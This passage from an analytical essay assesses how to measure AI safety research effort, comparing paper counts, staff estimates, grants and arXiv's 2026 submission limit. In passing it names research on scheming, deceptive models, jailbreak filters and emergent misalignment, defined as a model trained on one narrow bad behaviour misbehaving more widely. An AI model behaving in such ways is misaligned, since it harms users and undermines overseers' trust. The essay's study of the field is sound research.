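Riedel and Deibel's hand-made database has gaps for a different reason, because they relied on safety organisations and existing reviews to find papers. This probably favoured established topics over new ones, which reviewers had not yet noticed. They knew the collection was incomplete and asked readers for a method that would find more papers per hour of work.

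The Almanac covers far more outlets than any conference count, but its coverage of Chinese research has worsened. ETO explains that it and many other organisations outside China have lost access to sources that included journals published only there. The figure of 12% for safety articles with an author at a Chinese organisation is therefore probably too low. The share for any topic could be too high or too low, since nothing published about the missing articles shows what they cover.

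About half of the 280 million records in the Almanac's database, across all subjects, have no abstract, so the classifier may have to rely on the title. That share is probably lower for recent AI research, but the classifier can easily miss an article with an uninformative title and no abstract.

ETO warns that its database may also be missing a significant share of articles from the latest two years, because its sources take time to add them. If so, the field's growth will look slower than it was, and topics that became popular recently, such as attacks on chatbots, will probably look smaller than they are.

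These gaps affect small topics much more than large ones. Adding the Shallow Review's 22 outputs on control to Silva and Oduro's count would raise control from 2 papers to 24, but its share of safety research would still be only 1.1%. Interpretability, with 761 papers, would still be by far the largest topic.

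## Do paper counts measure research effort?

Interpretability leads both conference counts, but this may not mean that researchers put the most work into it. That conclusion assumes that a paper takes about the same amount of work on every topic, and that people publish the same share of their work on every topic. Comparing years also assumes that a paper in 2026 takes as much work as one did in 2020. Treating the counts as the priorities of the AI safety community assumes that members of that community wrote the papers. There is evidence against all four assumptions.

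### Papers per person

The effort behind a paper varies a lot, even within one topic. The Shallow Review's web page on the interpretability agenda *Sparse Coding* lists *Circuit Tracing*, which has 27 authors, and a paper on topological data analysis, which has one. Each adds 1 to the total. Counting authors wouldn't solve the problem, because people divide their time. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind co-authored 12 of the papers on that page, so he can't have spent a full working year on each.

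The differences between topics are larger. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* estimates how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) work on many of the research agendas it covers, so readers can compare staffing with output for those agendas.

| Agenda | Estimated FTEs | Listed outputs | Outputs per 100 FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (during and after pretraining) | over 500 | 18 | under 4 |
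| Safeguards | 100 or more | 6 | 6 or fewer |
| Reverse engineering | 100–200 | 33 | 17–33 |
| Sparse coding | 50–100 | 44 | 44–88 |
| Control | 5–50 | 22 | 44–440 |
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | 10 | 12 | 120 |

Sparse coding has more than twice as many outputs as iterative alignment but at most a fifth as many people. If the estimates are right, it has at least 12 times as many listed outputs per person.

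The last column is a poor measure of productivity. The review lists only "some outputs" for each agenda, and its staff figures are guesses, with a tenfold range for control. Its estimate of more than 500 people for iterative alignment is true only "in some sense", because it includes the company teams that train models after pretraining, whose work makes models more useful to customers as well as better behaved. Much of the contrast therefore depends on how much of this work counts as safety research. If only a tenth of it did, iterative alignment would have about 36 outputs per 100 FTEs, not far below the bottom of the range for sparse coding.

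Safeguards are a clearer case, since their whole purpose is to block harmful requests. One of the six outputs is a paper on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters against jailbreaks. Its title mentions thousands of hours of red-teaming. A company that runs such filters also needs people to maintain them and respond to new attacks, and most of that work never becomes a paper.

Companies also choose which results to publish. In 2024 IAPS collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published since January 2022. It found 19 on mechanistic interpretability and none on controlling untrusted AI systems or on multi-agent safety. IAPS warned that companies might withhold safety research because it would help competitors build more capable models, because it might matter to national security, or because nobody wanted to write it up. Interpretability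 results are fairly harmless to publish, but a paper on defending a model can teach attackers how to get past the defence. Published papers therefore probably overrepresent the companies' interpretability research and underrepresent their work on robustness.

### How many people work on AI safety?

Stephen McAleese, who co-wrote the 2024 Shallow Review, tried to count people instead of papers. In September 2025, McAleese estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from estimates of 300 and 100 for 2022.

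McAleese searched for organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff each had. The technical list has 70 entries, including companies, charities, university groups and a few individuals. It gives the year each one started, which McAleese used to estimate annual growth of 24% in organisations and 21% in FTEs.

The table below adds up the entries for organisations that were still active. They come to 624 FTEs, slightly more than McAleese's own total of 620. The paper shares come from the Tracker.

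| Topic | FTEs | Share of FTEs | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 210 | 34% | no such category |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% | 28% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 16% | 2.4% (dangerous capabilities) |
| Language-model safety | 82 | 13% | no such category |
| Control | 11 | 2% | 0.4% |
| Multi-agent safety | 11 | 2% | 1.9% |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 1% | 1.2% |

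Interpretability is the largest specific topic by either measure, but its lead in the count of people is much less certain. McAleese put each organisation in a single category and counted all 40 FTEs at Anthropic under interpretability. The Shallow Review names 13 safety teams at Anthropic, only one of which is the interpretability team. Without those 40, interpretability would fall to 82 FTEs, behind evaluations.

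The gap between people and papers is largest for evaluations. All 100 evaluations FTEs are at three organisations: the UK AI Security Institute (50), METR (31) and Apollo Research (19). These organisations may publish much of their work as reports instead of conference papers. Part of the gap could also come from how the categories are drawn. If red-teaming and scheming counted as evaluations, their share of the Tracker's papers would rise from 2.4% to 16%, the same as their share of FTEs. The UK institute also works on control and debate, so not all of its 50 people belong under evaluations.

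The paper count probably understates the work on control. Redwood Research supplies 10 of the 11 FTEs, and that total leaves out the control teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind listed in the Shallow Review. Control's share of people is therefore probably higher than 2%, which is already several times its share of conference papers.

The list has some errors. Apart Research appears twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese wrote that language-model safety was among the top three categories by both number of organisations and FTEs, although evaluations have more FTEs in the table. McAleese promised additions after readers named missing organisations, so the table may be newer than that statement.

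A more serious objection came from a reader who works on technical safety at a university. The reader argued that McAleese's count of people at AI safety organisations greatly understates the number working on AI safety, because many researchers do such work without using that label or belonging to a group that uses it. The reader suggested looking at Chinese research institutes and at American university programmes in "responsible AI". Another reader thought that dozens of organisations were missing.

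McAleese agreed that the list leaves people out, and gave the example of a language-model researcher who spends half the week on alignment methods and half on ordinary benchmarks. The list also overcounts to some extent, since not everyone at a safety organisation works on safety. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which McAleese had counted as 25 non-technical FTEs, thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the governance of very powerful AI.

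The disagreement over companies is even larger. McAleese gives a total of 90 FTEs across Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, while the Shallow Review gives more than 500 for iterative alignment alone, mostly at companies. The two figures probably cover many of the same employees but differ on whether training a chatbot to follow instructions counts as safety research. Depending on that definition, a total for the whole field could be 600 or well over 1,000.

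### Who writes safety papers?

Between 2022 and 2025, McAleese's estimate of technical staff roughly doubled, while the Tracker's yearly count of safety papers rose more than 15-fold. If staff at safety organisations alone accounted for that rise, each would have had to publish more than seven times as many conference papers as before.

The Tracker offers a better explanation, that most of the growth came from people outside those organisations. It searched the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It then used a language model to check whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. It found a link to a listed organisation or funder in about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers whose full text it could retrieve.

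In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 retrievable papers did, or 16%. Nine papers are too few for a reliable baseline, but subtracting the 2026 papers from the totals leaves about 450 linked papers out of roughly 1,330 from 2019 to 2025, or about a third. The 2026 share was about half that.

The makers call their figures a lower bound and estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%. Leaving a group off their list could matter more, because all of that group's papers would count as unlinked.

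It is risky to treat topic shares as the priorities of the safety community, because about 800 of the 954 papers in 2026 came from people with no detected link to it, and their choices dominate the totals. Suppose 15 of the 150 linked papers were about scheming, and only 8 of the others were. Scheming would make up 10% of the linked papers but 2.4% of all papers. A reader who saw only the combined figure would think that safety organisations had neglected the topic.

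The real split could look quite different. The Tracker's public data include each paper's topic and the organisations behind it, so someone could calculate separate topic shares for linked and unlinked papers. These would show priorities far better than the combined table does.

Even then, a link is only a rough sign of who chose the topic. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, about a fifth of the linked ones, but a student whose stipend it paid may have chosen the subject alone. The ranking of organisations also depends on how credit is assigned. If each paper is credited only to the organisation that seems to have led it, the training programme MATS comes first with 48 papers, followed by the Montreal institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. If any affiliation counts, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. The makers admit that they were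 more generous to Mila than to the companies when choosing the lead organisation.

Researchers without a link may also care about safety. A professor with a university salary and a government grant might work on deceptive models out of fear of a catastrophe and still count as an outsider. The Tracker concludes that funders should now pay more attention to the quality and relevance of safety research than to the number of papers and researchers. That seems sensible if many newcomers write papers with little bearing on serious risks, but the affiliation data can't show whether they do.

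### When papers become cheaper to write

Someone comparing paper counts from 2020 and 2026 also has to consider that AI may have sped up research. If a team once needed six months for a paper and now needs three, it can publish twice as many papers without doing more work.

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each person to two submissions per calendar month. In arXiv's notice of the change, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explained that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could produce independent papers, so volunteer moderators only had to restrain the few people who far exceeded it. With AI tools, that limit may no longer hold. Monthly submissions doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris called the new rule a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors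 who use AI.

闻乐 (2026) reported in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while submissions to other categories roughly doubled. The number of AI researchers is unlikely to have grown sixfold in two years, so submissions per researcher have probably risen a lot.

Some of the extra papers contain little research. Gault (2026) reported that arXiv had complained of thin, narrow papers and of "salami papers", in which researchers cut one study into several articles. A team that tests three jailbreaks might now write three papers where it would once have written one, and a mapping would then count three times as much red-teaming for the same work.

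Other papers may be good. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the limit, argues that researchers with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days instead of months, and that this is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. If so, the new papers could be as valuable as the old ones, but each would represent less human work, so paper counts would be a worse measure of effort.

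Safety's share of AI papers is a safer measure of research effort than the total number of safety papers. If AI halved the work needed for every paper, the total might double, but the share would stay the same. However, AI probably reduces the work more for some topics than for others. A language model can write thousands of test prompts for a jailbreak study in an afternoon, but a study of how people supervise AI still takes as long as its participants need. Topics that are easy to automate could therefore gain share without attracting more researchers.

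Conference counts have some protection, because reviewers at the Tracker's three conferences reject most submissions. But these conferences accept more papers when they receive more, and they accepted almost twice as many in 2025 as in 2023.

The limit will distort counts that draw on preprints. It applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to avoid it by having different members submit, which someone who works alone can't do. Rejected submissions also count toward the limit, as Avasthi points out. If the number of preprints on a topic levels off after October 2026, the cause could be the limit rather than a loss of interest.

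An earlier rule may already have had such an effect. In autumn 2025 arXiv announced that it would accept computer science review articles and position papers only after peer review. A mapping that relies on preprints may therefore find fewer papers that set out open problems or argue for a new direction, even if researchers write just as many.

### Better measures of effort

Staff time would be the most direct alternative to paper counts, and the one with the most data. Both existing sources could be much better if they asked researchers how they divide their year among topics, instead of assigning a whole organisation to one topic or guessing a range. Companies would be the hardest to cover. The Shallow Review gives only rough upper limits for the share of staff on safety teams at five large AI companies, from under 1% to under 5%, and doesn't break down those staff by topic.

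Grants are easier to check because many funders publish them. They can also show research effort earlier than papers do, because the work a grant pays for may not appear as a paper for two years. But the Shallow Review usually names an agenda's funders without amounts, and for sparse coding it lists the funders as "everyone, roughly". One exception is $289,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund to the Center for AI Safety, listed under research on models' values. Another is more than $1 million from Coefficient Giving for research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely. Grants also leave out what companies spend on their own research, which is probably most of the money in iterative alignment and safeguards.

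Least is known about compute, the processing power used to train models and run experiments. The Shallow Review reports that Google DeepMind spent £1.3 billion in 2024, but this covers all its work and excludes most of the cost of computing. None of the mappings gives a figure for the compute used on any safety topic. That gap will matter more as AI systems do more of the research, because five people directing thousands of automated experiments would still count as five full-time equivalents. The Shallow Review seems to recognise this problem, since it labels its figures for safety staff "Not counting the AIs".
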